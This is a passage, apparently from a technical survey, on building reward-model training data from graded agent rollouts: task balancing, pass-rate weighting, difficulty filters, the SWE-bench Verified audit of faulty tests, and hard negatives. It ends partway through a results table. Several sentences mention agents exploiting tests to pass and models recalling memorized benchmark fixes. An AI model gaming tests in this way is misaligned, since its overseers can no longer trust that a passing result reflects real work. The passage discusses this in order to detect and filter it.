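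The average also obscures differences between the three models. Balancing by problem did worst of all with candidates from Mistral 7B. Its advantage comes mostly from Llama 70B, where it grows with the number of candidates. There, unbalanced training solved 70.6% of problems when choosing among four candidates but only 67.2% when choosing among 64, while balancing by problem rose from 69.4% to 72.0%. The 24-problem lead at 64 candidates is harder to attribute to chance. Training on both outcomes for every problem may have reduced the inflated scores for wrong solutions that were a problem for Cobbe and colleagues and Nebius when they had many candidates.

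Balancing by problem probably did this with less data. If both kinds of balancing work by discarding solutions, balancing by problem can never keep more solutions than balancing across the whole dataset. Suppose three problems have eight solutions each, of which eight, four and zero are correct. That makes 12 correct and 12 incorrect solutions, so balancing across the dataset keeps all 24. Balancing by problem keeps only the eight solutions to the second problem.

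Paired training needs the same kind of data as balancing by problem, so the results suggest a rough split of the 2.6-point gap between data and loss. Balancing by problem instead of across the whole dataset, with the loss unchanged, adds 1.2 points, and then switching to the pairwise loss adds another 1.4. These gaps are small, so the split is only a guide, but both the data and the loss seem to contribute.

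The score formula may also make balancing look less useful than it would be for an ordinary reward model. The trained model's probabilities for all possible solutions to a problem must sum to 1, so it can't make every solution more likely. The average score over the original model's own solutions to a problem is therefore at most zero, and the pointwise loss treats a score of zero as a 50% chance of being correct. The trained model can lower its scores for all the usual solutions to a hard problem by moving probability to text that the original model would rarely write, but it can't raise them all on an easy problem. A reward model that outputs an unrestricted number can do both, so it can more easily score the problem instead of the solution.

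When Yuan and colleagues combined the scores with voting, unbalanced pointwise training overtook paired training. They added up the scores of all candidates with the same final answer and chose the answer with the highest total. Adding a constant to every score on a problem can change which total is highest, because an answer shared by ten candidates gains ten times as much as an answer given once. Paired training provides no direct signal about the overall level of the scores, which may be why it fell behind. Voting is less useful for coding agents, whose attempts rarely end in identical code.

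### More problems or more solutions per problem

Yuan and colleagues also varied the amount of data in two ways. First, they trained on 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of the problems, with all eight solutions to each. Second, they trained on all the problems, with two, four or eight solutions to each. For pointwise training, they also tried one solution per problem.

Adding more problems and adding more solutions per problem both generally helped. The trend was clear with candidates from Mistral 7B and Llama 8B but less regular with those from Llama 70B. The number of solutions per problem made the larger difference.

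For paired training, that is a fair comparison of the two, because a quarter of the problems with eight solutions each and all the problems with two each both come to about 66,000 solutions. Having only two solutions per problem hurt paired training more, because the two often have the same grade and then form no pair. On a problem that the model solves half the time, two solutions yield half a pair on average. Eight yield 2.9 pairs if each solution is used at most once, so four times the solutions per problem give nearly six times the pairs, while four times the problems would give only four times the pairs.

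The pointwise comparison is less even, because the smallest setting, with one solution per problem, had only half as much data as the setting with a quarter of the problems. One solution per problem leaves no contrast within problems, yet the reward model still picked better solutions than a single attempt would give, for all three models. It must have learned from differences between solutions to different problems, and some of what it learned carried over to choosing between solutions to the same problem.

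The extra solutions didn't have to be especially varied. Removing solutions that overlapped heavily in wording lowered the paired training score from 50.4% to 48.2%, about the drop expected from the smaller dataset alone. Replacing four of the eight solutions with ones from Llama 8B before its instruction training gave 49.9%. Adding problems from other fields didn't help either. General questions gave 50.2% and coding problems gave 49.9%, so extra problems have to be of the relevant kind. Each percentage is the average of a method's nine individual results. Variety may matter more when a reward model has to work in new agent environments.

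Despite these results, extra solutions may not be able to replace extra problems indefinitely. In the error bound that Lee and colleagues prove for pairwise training, the part due to noisy rewards shrinks as the total number of rollouts grows, but another part shrinks only as the number of tasks grows. The mathematics dataset has many tasks and few rollouts per task, with eight solutions to each of 33,000 problems, so one would expect more rollouts to help. A coding dataset with 200 tasks and 100 rollouts per task might well gain more from new tasks.

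### Removing the task from the score

Balancing by problem is one way to stop a reward model from lowering its loss by recognising the task. A more exact method is to remove the task's effect from the loss.

Suppose the log odds that a rollout passes are c + s, so the probability of a pass is σ(c + s). The task term c is the same for every rollout on a task and is high for easy tasks. The rollout term s depends on what the agent did and is the part the reward model should learn.

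Take a task with three rollouts, of which exactly one passed. The probability that the first passes and the other two fail is

e^(c + s₁) / D, where D = (1 + e^(c + s₁))(1 + e^(c + s₂))(1 + e^(c + s₃))

The probabilities that only the second or only the third passes have the same denominator D. So if we already know that exactly one rollout passed, the probability that it was the first is

e^(c + s₁) / (e^(c + s₁) + e^(c + s₂) + e^(c + s₃)) = e^(s₁) / (e^(s₁) + e^(s₂) + e^(s₃))

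The task term cancels out. For example, if the rollout terms are 2, 0 and 0, there is a 0.79 probability that the first rollout is the one that passed, whether the task is easy or hard.

The same thing happens with any number of passes k among n rollouts. Every way of choosing which k rollouts passed contributes the same factor e^(kc), so it drops out:

P(these k passed, given that k passed) = e^(sum of s over these k) / Σ e^(sum of s over a set of k)

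The sum in the denominator runs over every set of k rollouts, and there are 70 such sets when four out of eight pass. The loss is the negative logarithm of this probability. With one pass and one failure, it reduces to the Bradley–Terry loss, −log σ(s_pass − s_fail). *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) proves that the Bradley–Terry loss also ignores any term that depends only on the prompt.

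If all the rollouts passed, or none did, there is only one possible set. Its probability is 1 whatever the scores are, so the loss is zero and the model learns nothing from the task.

Statisticians call this conditional logistic regression. Chamberlain (1980) developed it in *Analysis of Covariance With Qualitative Data* for data with many small groups, such as siblings in families or repeated observations of the same people. In a later handbook chapter, Chamberlain notes that groups whose outcomes are all 0 or all 1 "contribute zero" to the likelihood.

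Keeping the task term and estimating it separately for each task biases the estimated effect when groups are small, as the chapter explains. In a simple case with two observations per group, the estimate converges to twice the true value, and adding more groups doesn't help because each one adds another term to estimate. A neural reward model has no explicit parameter for each task, but one that can memorise tasks may have a similar problem.

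The method assumes that outcomes are independent once the task and rollout terms are fixed. The model also learns only which of two rollouts is more likely to have passed, not how likely either is to have passed. That is enough for best-of-k, but a system that stops early once an attempt looks good enough would need to restore the task term.

### Weighting rollouts by the task's pass rate

A simpler version of this is to subtract the task's pass rate from each grade. The connection comes from the gradient. Under the conditional loss, the push on a rollout's score is its grade minus the model's current probability that it was among the k that passed. If all the scores on the task are equal, that probability is k/n, the measured pass rate. So the push is

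weight = grade − k/n

A positive weight raises the score and a negative one lowers it. If the agent passed a task once in eight attempts, the pass has a weight of 1 − 0.125 = +0.875 and each failure has −0.125. If it passed seven times in eight, each pass has +0.125 and the failure has −0.875. If it always passed or always failed, every weight is zero.

This makes sense because a pass on a task that the agent nearly always passes gives little information about the rollout, while the one failure there is more informative. The weights on a task always sum to zero, so raising all its scores by the same amount doesn't change the weighted sum. That sum also compares every pass with every failure, since it equals the sum of (s_pass − s_fail) over all k(n − k) pairs, divided by n.

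Tasks with an even split still count for more. If we ignore signs, the weights add up to 4 on a task with four passes in eight but only 1.75 on a task with one or seven. Some methods for training agents also divide by the standard deviation of the task's grades, √(p(1 − p)), where p is the measured pass rate. For one pass in eight that is 0.33, so the pass goes from +0.875 to +2.65. Another option is to average over a task's pairs instead of adding them up. The table shows the weights of each pass and each failure under the three schemes, when all the scores are equal:

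| Passes out of 8 | Subtract the pass rate | Also divide by standard deviation | Average over pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.875 / −0.125 | +2.65 / −0.38 | +1 / −0.14 |
| 4 | +0.5 / −0.5 | +1 / −1 | +0.25 / −0.25 |
| 7 | +0.125 / −0.875 | +0.38 / −2.65 | +0.14 / −1 |
| Total weight, 4 passes compared with 1 or 7 | 2.3 times | 1.5 times | equal |

Dividing by the standard deviation only narrows the difference between tasks, while averaging over pairs removes it. *AceMath* (2024) averages over pairs to train a mathematics reward model on six solutions per problem, dividing the loss on each problem by its k(6 − k) pairs, where k is the number of correct solutions.

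Giving lopsided tasks more weight makes training more sensitive to wrong grades. Suppose a task is beyond the agent, but the tests wrongly pass 2% of failed attempts. With eight attempts, there is a 15% chance of at least one false pass. A single false pass makes a uniform task look like a rare success, and dividing by the standard deviation triples its weight. With one pass in 64 attempts, the pass would have a weight of 7.9. On a uniform task the standard deviation is zero, so the trainer has to skip the task or add a small constant to avoid dividing by zero.

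It also matters whether these numbers serve as weights or as targets. Lee and colleagues' pairwise method trains on squared errors. Instead of looping over pairs, it can subtract the task's average error from each of the model's errors and square the results. This centres the scores as well as the grades, so a uniform task still affects training: its rollouts have identical grades, and the loss pushes their scores together. For eight failures, this would teach the model that an almost correct fix and an empty edit are equally good. The conditional loss does not push scores together on uniform tasks.

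Later methods combine these pieces differently. PRIME trains a reward model of Yuan and colleagues' type alongside the model that writes the solutions. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), it keeps only problems with both right and wrong solutions and then uses ordinary cross-entropy. To update the model that writes the solutions, PRIME takes each solution's result and subtracts the average result of the others on that problem, without dividing by the standard deviation. With pass/fail grades and eight solutions per problem, the weights are 8/7 times those in the first column. *Agentic Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Step Rewards* (2025) extends the paired version to agents that act in many steps. It trains on pairs of rollouts from the same task prompt and shows that the loss is a Bradley–Terry loss in which a rollout's score is the sum of its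 step scores.

### The case for comparing across tasks

All of these methods throw away uniform tasks, which can be most of the data. Pointwise training keeps them, and Yuan and colleagues' test with one solution per problem suggests they are worth keeping.

Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, go further and argue for deliberately comparing answers to different prompts. Their setting is chat, where annotators choose the better of two answers. A reward model only has to put answers in the right order, and the Bradley–Terry model, which was made for players in a tournament, does not mathematically require the two answers to share a prompt.

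The main argument for comparing answers to different prompts is that they differ more in quality on average, so the labels should be more accurate. Annotators make more mistakes when two answers are close in quality, and two answers from one model to one prompt often are. In a worked example with normally distributed quality, annotators choose correctly 67% of the time, and doubling the spread in quality raises this to 78%.

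Sun and colleagues' experiments support this. They simulated annotators with an existing reward model, trained new reward models on 40,000 comparisons, and used each one to choose among 500 answers to the same prompt. Training on comparisons across prompts led to better choices than training on comparisons within prompts. The advantage was largest when the two answers to a prompt were of similar quality, and it mostly disappeared when the researchers paired the best of ten answers to a prompt with the worst.

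Graded rollouts are closer to that last case, since a pass and a failure on the same task differ in outcome by construction. The argument about annotation errors also no longer applies, because automatic tests grade each rollout separately and the grades don't become more accurate when the two rollouts in a pair are further apart.

Comparisons across tasks also bring back the shortcut that conditioning removes. If a pair joins a pass and a failure from two tasks with pass rates of 90% and 10%, the pass comes from the easier task 81 times out of 82, so a reward model could rank nearly all such pairs correctly from the task descriptions alone. This is unavoidable with uniform tasks, because a pass from an always-passed task can only be paired with a failure from another task.

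Still, Sun and colleagues measured success by choices within a prompt, and training across prompts improved those choices. So the shortcut doesn't always keep a reward model from learning to compare responses to the same prompt. A follow-up, *Reviving The Classics* (Shen, Sun and Ton, 2025), tested eight ways of choosing which comparisons to send to annotators. Allowing comparisons across prompts made learning more efficient in most cases, again on simulated chat preferences. The method that benefited most selects the pairs for which the current reward model's predictions are least certain. This method may be useful for agent data, since it would skip pairs that the model can already decide from the difficulty of the tasks. However, neither paper tested pass/fail grades.

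Sun and colleagues also compared the pairwise Bradley–Terry loss with a pointwise classifier, which labels each answer separately as a winner or a loser. The classifier was usually better, and wrong labels hurt it less, but the Bradley–Terry loss did better when fewer than 10% of the labels were wrong. By that standard, pairwise training suits rollouts with reliable tests, though pointwise training may be safer when many of the tests are faulty.

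More recent evidence on the choice of loss is also mixed. *Bradley-Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary* (2025) proves that reducing a reward model's squared error on individual answers also lowers an upper bound on how often it puts pairs in the wrong order. This bound is useful if the error gets close to zero, but it guarantees little for a model that has learned only how difficult each task is. If half the tasks have a 90% pass rate and half have a 10% pass rate, such a model cuts the squared error against the grades from 0.25 to 0.09 without ranking the rollouts within any task.

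*The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (2026) has the cleaner experiment, because it trains with both losses on the same balanced pairs. The models score single steps of a solution. With pointwise training, they accepted 67% of wrong steps as correct, compared with 62% with pairwise training. The paper attributes the difference to the pointwise loss, which optimizes the absolute level of the scores as well as their order. If a correct step scores 0.85 and a wrong one 0.80, the order is already right, but the pointwise loss keeps pushing the wrong step's score towards zero. The false-positive rate is an awkward test of this explanation, though, because it also depends on the absolute level. Lowering every score by the same amount would reduce the rate without improving the order of any pair.

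Lee and colleagues collect earlier comparisons of the two kinds of training, and those results are also mixed. Pairwise training did better in a study of mathematical reasoning and in one of speech quality. Neither kind was consistently better on Atari games, and in a set of ranking experiments, which kind did better depended on how the model measured similarity between examples. Agent datasets with many pass rates near 0 and 1 have large differences between tasks, which pairwise training removes, but they have few tasks with both passes and failures from which to form pairs.

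## Difficulty filters and the SWE-bench Verified audit: hard tasks or broken ones

The simplest way to handle tasks that an agent nearly always passes or fails is to remove them with a difficulty filter, which keeps only tasks whose measured pass rate lies in a chosen range. This leaves a dataset with a higher share of tasks that the agent sometimes passes and sometimes fails. But a pass rate near zero can result from either a hard task or a faulty test, and the filter doesn't distinguish between them.

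### From attempts to a band

The agent attempts each task K times, and the trainer keeps the task if the share of passes, which estimates its pass rate, falls inside a band. *Efficient Agentic Reasoning Through Self-Regulated Simulative Planning* (Deng, Hou and colleagues, 2026) used 16 attempts and a band from 1/16 to 15/16 for an agent that works on mathematics, science and data tables. This band keeps exactly the tasks with at least one pass and at least one failure in those 16 attempts.

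The agent can stop attempting a task as soon as it has produced one pass and one failure. At a 50% pass rate that takes three attempts on average, but at 2% it takes about 14 of the 16, so the saving is small where the filter matters most. For questions that need web searches, even stopping early was too expensive. Deng and colleagues instead had another language model answer each question 32 times from memory, and kept the questions it got right less than 30% of the time. That rule removes easy questions but has no lower limit, so it also keeps unanswerable ones.

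Deng and colleagues built their filter for training the agent itself, with a method that learns nothing from a group of attempts that all receive the same reward. Because the agent attempts the selected tasks again during training, the filter can only forecast whether the new attempts will differ in reward. If the true pass rate is 2%, a new group of eight attempts includes both passes and failures only 15% of the time, even if a rollout passed during filtering. A reward model, however, can be trained on the filter's 16 rollouts directly. One pass and 15 failures then supply 15 pass-fail pairs whatever the true pass rate is, provided the grades are right.

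*Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* (2024) filters data for a process reward model, which scores each step of a solution separately. Its method, OmegaPRM, has a model answer each of 12,000 competition mathematics questions 32 times, then drops every question with no correct answers or no wrong ones. It does this because of how it labels steps: the model finishes a partial solution eight times, and the share of correct final answers becomes the label.

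Very hard questions make those labels too pessimistic. If the model can finish a good partial solution only 5% of the time, all eight continuations fail 66% of the time, and the good steps look bad. Very easy questions cause the opposite error, because the model may reach the right answer despite a wrong step.

After filtering, the researchers collected 1.5 million step labels and trained a reward model on them. Using the model to weight votes among 64 answers to each test question raised the share solved on MATH-500 to 69.4%, from 67.2% with unweighted votes. They didn't train a version without the filter, so we don't know how much it contributed to that gain. The comparison Shi and Jin ran with their verifier is clearer evidence for filtering. OmegaPRM's reason for filtering applies less directly to agent rollouts, because a test suite grades a finished rollout without any continuations.

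### What 16 attempts can show

A task with a true pass rate of 2% fails all 16 attempts with probability 0.98^16 = 0.72, so it passes at least once about 28% of the time. The table gives the chance that a task survives each of three filters: the one from Deng and colleagues, a stricter one they used later, and OmegaPRM's.

| True pass rate | 16 attempts, keep 1–15 passes | 8 attempts, keep 1–6 passes | 32 attempts, keep 1–31 passes |
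|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 28% | 15% | 48% |
| 5% | 56% | 34% | 81% |
| 10% | 81% | 57% | 97% |
| 50% | 100% | 96% | 100% |
| 90% | 81% | 19% | 97% |
| 95% | 56% | 6% | 81% |
| 98% | 28% | 1% | 48% |

None of these filters has a sharp cutoff, and a rule that requires only one pass becomes looser as the number of attempts increases. With eight attempts, a task with a true pass rate of 8.3% has an even chance of passing at least once. With 16 attempts, the pass rate needed for an even chance is 4.2%, and with 32 it is 2.1%. "At least one pass" therefore describes a different level of difficulty in each dataset.

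The errors add up when hard tasks are common. Suppose a collection has 1,000 tasks with a 2% pass rate and 200 with a 30% pass rate. The 16-attempt filter keeps about 276 of the first group and 199 of the second, so the agent almost never passes most of the remaining tasks. A team that runs more attempts at these tasks will find many of them much less balanced than it expected from the filter.

### Why the band moves

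A task's pass rate depends on the agent as well as the task, so the most useful tasks change as the agent improves. If further training multiplies the agent's odds of success by nine on every task, a task with a 10% pass rate moves to 50%, one at 50% to 90%, and one at 1% to about 8%.

Deng and colleagues saw this between two versions of their agent. The second was stronger before reinforcement learning began, so they tightened the band to between 1/8 and 6/8, with eight attempts per task. As the table shows, this mostly removes easy tasks. A task with a 90% pass rate had an 81% chance of being kept under the old filter and has a 19% chance under the new one. After 160 training steps, they filtered again, using the partly trained agent to choose new tasks for the last 40 steps.

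A reward-model dataset doesn't go out of date in the same way, because the results of old rollouts don't change. But a newer agent may always pass tasks that the old agent passed only sometimes. If the reward model will judge the newer agent, refreshing the data requires new rollouts as well as a new difficulty band.

### The tasks that o3 kept failing

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives the strongest reason to distrust very low pass rates. SWE-bench Verified had already been screened. In 2024, three experts reviewed each of 1,699 tasks from the original SWE-bench to select 500 without obvious faults in the description or tests.

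For the new audit, OpenAI ran its o3 model 64 times and picked out the 138 tasks that it did not solve consistently. At least six experienced software engineers independently reviewed each of them, and another team checked every problem that a reviewer flagged. The engineers found serious faults in 59.4% of the tasks, which is 82 of the 138:

| Finding | Share of audited tasks | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
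| Tests too narrow: they require one particular implementation | 35.5% | 49 |
| Tests too wide: they check behaviour the description never asked for | 18.8% | 26 |
| Other faults | 5.1% | 7 |
| No serious fault found | 40.6% | 56 |

One task with narrow tests comes from pylint, a tool that checks Python code. The task is to make pylint's diagrams show type hints. The tests import a function called `get_annotation`, which the original developers wrote but the task description never mentions. An agent that adds the feature correctly but gives the function another name fails before any test runs.

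A task from the mathematics library SymPy shows the other common fault. Its tests come from a code change that fixed three bugs in one function, but the task description covers only one of them. OpenAI often saw models fix the described bug correctly and then fail the tests for the other two.

The 59.4% fault rate applies only to tasks that gave o3 trouble. The 82 faulty tasks are 16.4% of the whole benchmark, and that is a minimum because nobody audited the other 362 tasks. Tests that are too lenient would likely be among those 362. Task collections without any expert screening probably have more faults, though the audit didn't cover them.

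Faulty tasks harm a reward model most when some attempts pass and others fail. Suppose eight attempts at the pylint task all add the feature correctly, but only one uses the name `get_annotation` and passes. One pass in eight is inside the band, so the filter keeps the task. The seven resulting pairs then train the reward model to prefer one solution over seven equally good ones because of its function name. If all eight had failed, the filter would have removed the task.

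This can happen because models have memorized public code. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks it had judged almost impossible. In one, the tests required a new Django parameter that the description doesn't clearly ask for, and the model recalled the parameter from around Django 4.1 in its written reasoning. OpenAI also got GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash to reproduce the fix or exact details of the description for some tasks. So a rare pass doesn't prove that a task is fair, and the rollout may have passed because of something a reward model can't detect in it.

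### How much a run of failures proves

More attempts help separate hard tasks from impossible ones. Suppose 10% of a collection is impossible, 20% has a true pass rate of 2%, and the rest is easy enough to pass at least once within a few attempts. After 16 attempts per task, the always-failed tasks include all the impossible ones (10% of the collection) and about 72% of the hard ones (14.5% of the collection). Only 41% of the always-failed tasks are impossible, so discarding them all would remove more solvable tasks than impossible ones. The impossible share rises to 65% after 64 attempts and 99% after 256.

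Few teams can run 256 attempts per task, so some inspect the tasks instead. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes how the AI company Reflection screens tasks for agent training. Reflection discards command-line terminal tasks that a strong model fails to solve within a fixed number of attempts, though it acknowledges that this doesn't prove a task impossible. For software engineering tasks, it has AI judges examine groups of rollouts with no successes and decide whether the cause is real difficulty, an unclear description, a broken environment or a grading error.

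Another of its judges checks for tests that reject reasonable solutions. Where practical, it writes an alternative solution that fits the description and runs the tests on it, which should catch cases like `get_annotation`. Reflection also checks for misleading signs that a task is easy, such as a question that gives away its own answer.

### Wrong answer keys

Comparing two models is a cheaper way to find suspicious tasks. Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, assembled training problems in mathematics, code, science, logic, simulation and tables. They ran a weak model and a strong one 16 times each on every problem, and removed a problem if any of these held:

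- The weak model passed at least 15 times.
- The strong model never passed.
- The weak model passed more often than the strong one.

The last rule targets problems that look easy for the wrong reason. Cheng and colleagues examined such problems and often found that the answer key was wrong. They suspect that the weak model had memorised the faulty question and answer during earlier training, while the strong model worked out the correct answer and was marked wrong. The labels on such a problem are reversed, so a reward model trained on them would learn to score the mistake above the correct solution.

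As written, though, the rule also removes many sound problems. If both models have a true pass rate of 50%, the weak one passes more often in 43% of comparisons by chance. Requiring a gap of several passes would make the rule more selective. The stricter rule would also be easy to apply to many reward-model datasets, which often contain rollouts from several agents on the same tasks.

The filter and stricter rules for mathematics and science together cut the collection from about 210,000 problems to 92,000. Science lost 89% of its problems, partly because a model graded the science answers and Cheng and colleagues trusted those grades less.

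### When most of the rare passes are false

Tests can also pass a wrong solution, and at very low pass rates even a small error rate of this kind does serious damage. Let t be the true success rate and f the chance that a wrong attempt passes anyway. If correct attempts always pass, then

share of passes that are real = t / (t + (1 − t)f)

With t = 1% and f = 2%, real passes make up 0.01 of all attempts and false passes 0.99 × 0.02 = 0.0198, so only 0.01 / 0.0298, or 34%, of passes are real. On easier tasks with the same f, 96% of passes are real at t = 30% and 98% at t = 50%.

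The opposite case is a task that the agent almost always solves. Suppose it truly succeeds 99% of the time and an unreliable test fails 2% of correct attempts. Then 1% of all attempts are real failures and 1.98% are false failures, so about two-thirds of the pass–fail pairs on this task compare two correct solutions.

A difficulty filter makes this worse because it selects tasks by their rare outcomes. An impossible task whose tests pass 2% of wrong attempts survives the 16-attempt filter as often as a hard task with a real 2% pass rate, but all of its passes are false positives.

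Requiring at least two passes in 16 lowers the impossible task's chance of surviving from 28% to 4%, but it also lowers the chance for a sound task with a 10% pass rate from 81% to 49%. The requirement works only if the false passes are independent accidents. If the tests reliably accept one common wrong fix, the impossible task will pass often enough to look like a sound task with a healthy mix of passes and failures.

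Checking the rare outcomes directly loses fewer good tasks, and there are few such outcomes to check. With 1,000 tasks at t = 1% and f = 2%, 16,000 attempts produce about 160 real passes and 317 false ones. Suppose a second check rejects 90% of the false passes and 5% of the real ones. About 152 real and 32 false passes remain, so 83% of the remaining passes are real. Reflection runs this kind of check on software and terminal tasks. A judge examines every passing solution for signs that the agent exploited the tests, and flagged solutions get no credit for correctness.

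*The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) describes a similar check on reward-model data. It also labels each step by completing the solution from that point eight times, and counts the step as wrong only if all eight completions fail. A large language model then judges the same steps, and the researchers drop examples where the two labels disagree. This removes doubtful labels without limiting difficulty, so a hard problem can stay if both methods agree on its labels.

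Narrow tests are harder to correct for, because they produce false failures on tasks that look hard. Suppose an agent solves a task correctly 60% of the time, but only 5% of those solutions happen to use the name the tests require. The measured pass rate is 3%, and 59% of the failures are correct solutions. Running more attempts repeats the error, and reviewing only the passes won't reveal it.

### What the filter keeps from the reward model

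Even if a filter makes no mistakes, a reward model trained on the filtered tasks may later face the kinds of tasks that were removed, because users' tasks aren't filtered. This matters little for best-of-k when every candidate fails. It matters more when a system has to decide whether an attempt is good enough to stop, or has to find one good attempt among hundreds of bad ones.

Shi and Jin trained their verifier only on mixed problems and tested it on a mathematics competition that included four cases of the second kind. Each of the four had one correct solution in 256, and the verifier picked it out for one of them. A problem with that pass rate would have had about a 6% chance of passing their 16-solution filter, so the training data can't have contained many like it. But the filter may not explain the three failures. Shi and Jin point out that all three involved spatial reasoning, which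 the underlying model was bad at.

Filtering may also narrow what a model learns. In agent training, Cheng and colleagues found that their difficulty filter improved results in the domain they trained on but reduced the benefit to other domains. They did not test whether the same holds for reward models.

The best evidence on how difficulty affects verifiers comes from *Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025). Each of 15 language models made 64 attempts at each of about 4,400 problems in mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning. A problem's difficulty was its average pass rate across all the models. The same models then acted as verifiers and judged a sample of the solutions, with four correct and four wrong per problem and model where possible.

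Verifiers accepted correct solutions more reliably on easier problems, in all three areas and across model families. They showed no clear trend with difficulty in how well they rejected wrong solutions. Zhou and colleagues suggest that a verifier often solves the problem itself and compares answers. On a hard problem, its own answer is more likely to be wrong, so it rejects a correct solution that disagrees with it. On hard problems, 39.1% of these wrongful rejections contained such a mistake.

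Shi and Jin seem to disagree, since they found that hard problems weren't necessarily hard to verify. But they combined all of the verifier's errors on each problem. Most solutions to a hard problem are wrong, and verifiers reject those about as well as they do on easier problems, so the total error can stay low even if the verifier rejects most of the few correct ones.

How well a verifier detects wrong solutions depends on which model wrote them. One large verifier rejected 68% of the wrong mathematics solutions from an older 8-billion-parameter model, but only 17% of those from a newer 32-billion-parameter model. The stronger model made fewer obvious mistakes, and its errors were part of otherwise consistent arguments. This is another reason to refresh reward-model data when the agent improves, since a reward model trained on old failures could learn to detect mistakes that the new agent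 rarely makes.

Zhou and colleagues prompted general-purpose models to act as verifiers, so the results may not carry over to reward models trained on graded rollouts. If they do, the most useful examples to add are correct attempts at hard tasks. Keeping the always-failed tasks wouldn't supply any without regrading. Collecting more attempts at hard tasks would supply some, but passes on those tasks are the most likely to be false, so each pass needs checking before it goes into the training set.

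## Failures that resemble successes: PRM800K, CodeScaler and Plan-RewardBench

Filtering and balancing determine which tasks supply failures, but not which failures to use. Researchers can choose hard negatives, which the current reward model scores highly, or near misses, which come close to success whatever their score. The distinction matters most when some grades are wrong. A good reward model gives high scores to correct rollouts that the tests rejected by mistake, so choosing hard negatives can also select these mislabeled rollouts.

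### Two programs that each fail one test

Suppose the task is to write a function that returns whether a year is a leap year. Leap years are divisible by 4, except that years ending in 00 must be divisible by 400. The tests check 20 years, and the only two ending in 00 are 1900 and 2000. Two failed programs contain these lines:

- Program A: `return year % 4 == 0 and year % 100 != 0`
- Program B: `return year % 4 == 0  # TODO: century years`

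Program A gets 2000 wrong and program B gets 1900 wrong. Each passes 19 of the 20 tests, so both are near misses. If the reward model gives A a score of 0.9 because the code looks complete, and B a score of 0.1 because of the comment that something is missing, then A is also a hard negative but B is not.

If training on A lowers its score to 0.2, A is no longer a hard negative but is still a near miss. A failure can also be a hard negative without being a near miss, such as a polished program that solves the wrong problem.

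For programs, the usual measure of closeness to success is the pass ratio, the share of tests a program passes (this differs from a task's pass rate). *Aletheia* (2026) uses it to build a difficult benchmark for code verifiers, in which every candidate passes at least 70% of the tests but only one passes them all. For mathematics, *Recycling Failures* (2026) counts wrong steps instead, so a failed solution with nine correct steps out of ten is one step away from success. Neither measure is perfect. For example, a program with a missing import can fail every test and still be one line from correct.

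### PRM800K: sending convincing mistakes to labellers

Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, built their dataset around hard negatives. PRM800K contains about 800,000 human labels on the steps of mathematics solutions, for training a process reward model. A language model could write solutions cheaply, but people had to label them, so the team wanted to spend the labels where the reward model was making mistakes. It repeated this loop ten times:

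1. A model based on GPT-4 writes many solutions to each problem.
2. An automatic grader checks the final answers.
3. The current best reward model scores the solutions, and the team selects the highest-scoring ones with wrong answers.
4. People label the steps of those solutions as positive, negative or neutral, and stop at the first negative one.
5. The team retrains the reward model on all the labels so far.

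A solution's score is the product of the probabilities the model gives to each step being correct, so ten steps at 0.97 each give a score of 0.74. If that solution's final answer is wrong, at least one step must be wrong, and the step labels will show where the model gave a high probability to an incorrect step. A wrong solution with a score of 0.01 may contain only an error to which the model already gave a low probability.

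This selection filled the dataset with failures. Only 13% of the solutions labelled in the loop ended in a correct answer, compared with 85% in a small first phase without the loop. But 74% of the labelled steps were correct, because a wrong solution often has several good steps before its first error. Each solution therefore contained the contrast between good and bad steps that the reward model needed.

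A pass/fail grade on a whole rollout has no such contrast. Lightman and colleagues also trained an outcome reward model, which gets one label per solution. They judged that training it on the PRM800K solutions alone would be a problem because so many were wrong, so they used 100 randomly sampled solutions per problem. Adding the selected solutions to random ones didn't improve that model, so hard negatives brought no benefit here. The paper reports this result in one sentence, without figures, but it is the part of the study closest to training on graded rollouts.

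The favourable result, which is for step labels, comes from a smaller experiment in which the team's largest reward model replaced the human labellers. A small selector model, trained on one solution per problem, scored 1,000 solutions to each problem. For training, the team chose 80% of the solutions from the highest-scoring wrong ones and 20% from the highest-scoring of the rest, right or wrong. They trained reward models on different amounts of this data and tested how well each one chose among 500 solutions. Lightman and colleagues compared the slopes of lines fitted with and without selection, and estimated that selection was about 2.6 times as data-efficient as labelling random solutions.

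The estimate has several limits. The model trained on the largest selected set, 200 solutions per problem, fell slightly below the fitted line. The team's best explanation is that choosing 200 out of 1,000 leaves too little variety. Retraining the selector between rounds was unstable, and the resulting reward models were no better. The experiment therefore supports selecting once with a fixed model. The full ten-round loop was never tested in a controlled experiment because repeating it with human labellers would have cost too much.

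The selector also saves only on labels, because all 1,000 solutions to a problem have to exist before it can choose among them. With coding agents the costs are usually reversed, and running the agent costs much more than running the tests. A team that has paid for 1,000 graded rollouts can train on all of them. Mining them for hard negatives would save training compute and keep easy failures from crowding out difficult ones, but it wouldn't reduce the cost of collecting the rollouts.

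A later paper, *Efficient Process Reward Model Training via Active Learning* (2025), instead collects step labels only for solutions in which the model's prediction for a step is uncertain. On a pool of 100,000 solutions, this performed about as well as training on the full pool, at half the annotation cost.

### CodeScaler: should a program that passes 70% of its tests count as a success?

In *CODESCALER*, Zhu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained a reward model on pairs of programs with the Bradley–Terry loss. The programs came from an 8-billion-parameter model during its reinforcement learning on 24,000 problems with verified tests. A program counted as a success only if it passed every test, so near misses such as programs A and B counted as failures. The team then trained a second version in which any program with a pass ratio above 0.7 counted as a success, including A and B.

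Zhu and colleagues first used each version as the reward for training an 8B model to write code. The figures are the percentage of programs that passed all their tests, averaged over eight attempts per problem:

| Reward during training | LiveCodeBench | CodeContests | MBPP | CodeForces | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 13.75 | 19.03 | 61.70 | 5.35 | 24.96 |
| Test results, no reward model | 23.60 | 32.00 | 76.01 | 16.43 | 37.01 |
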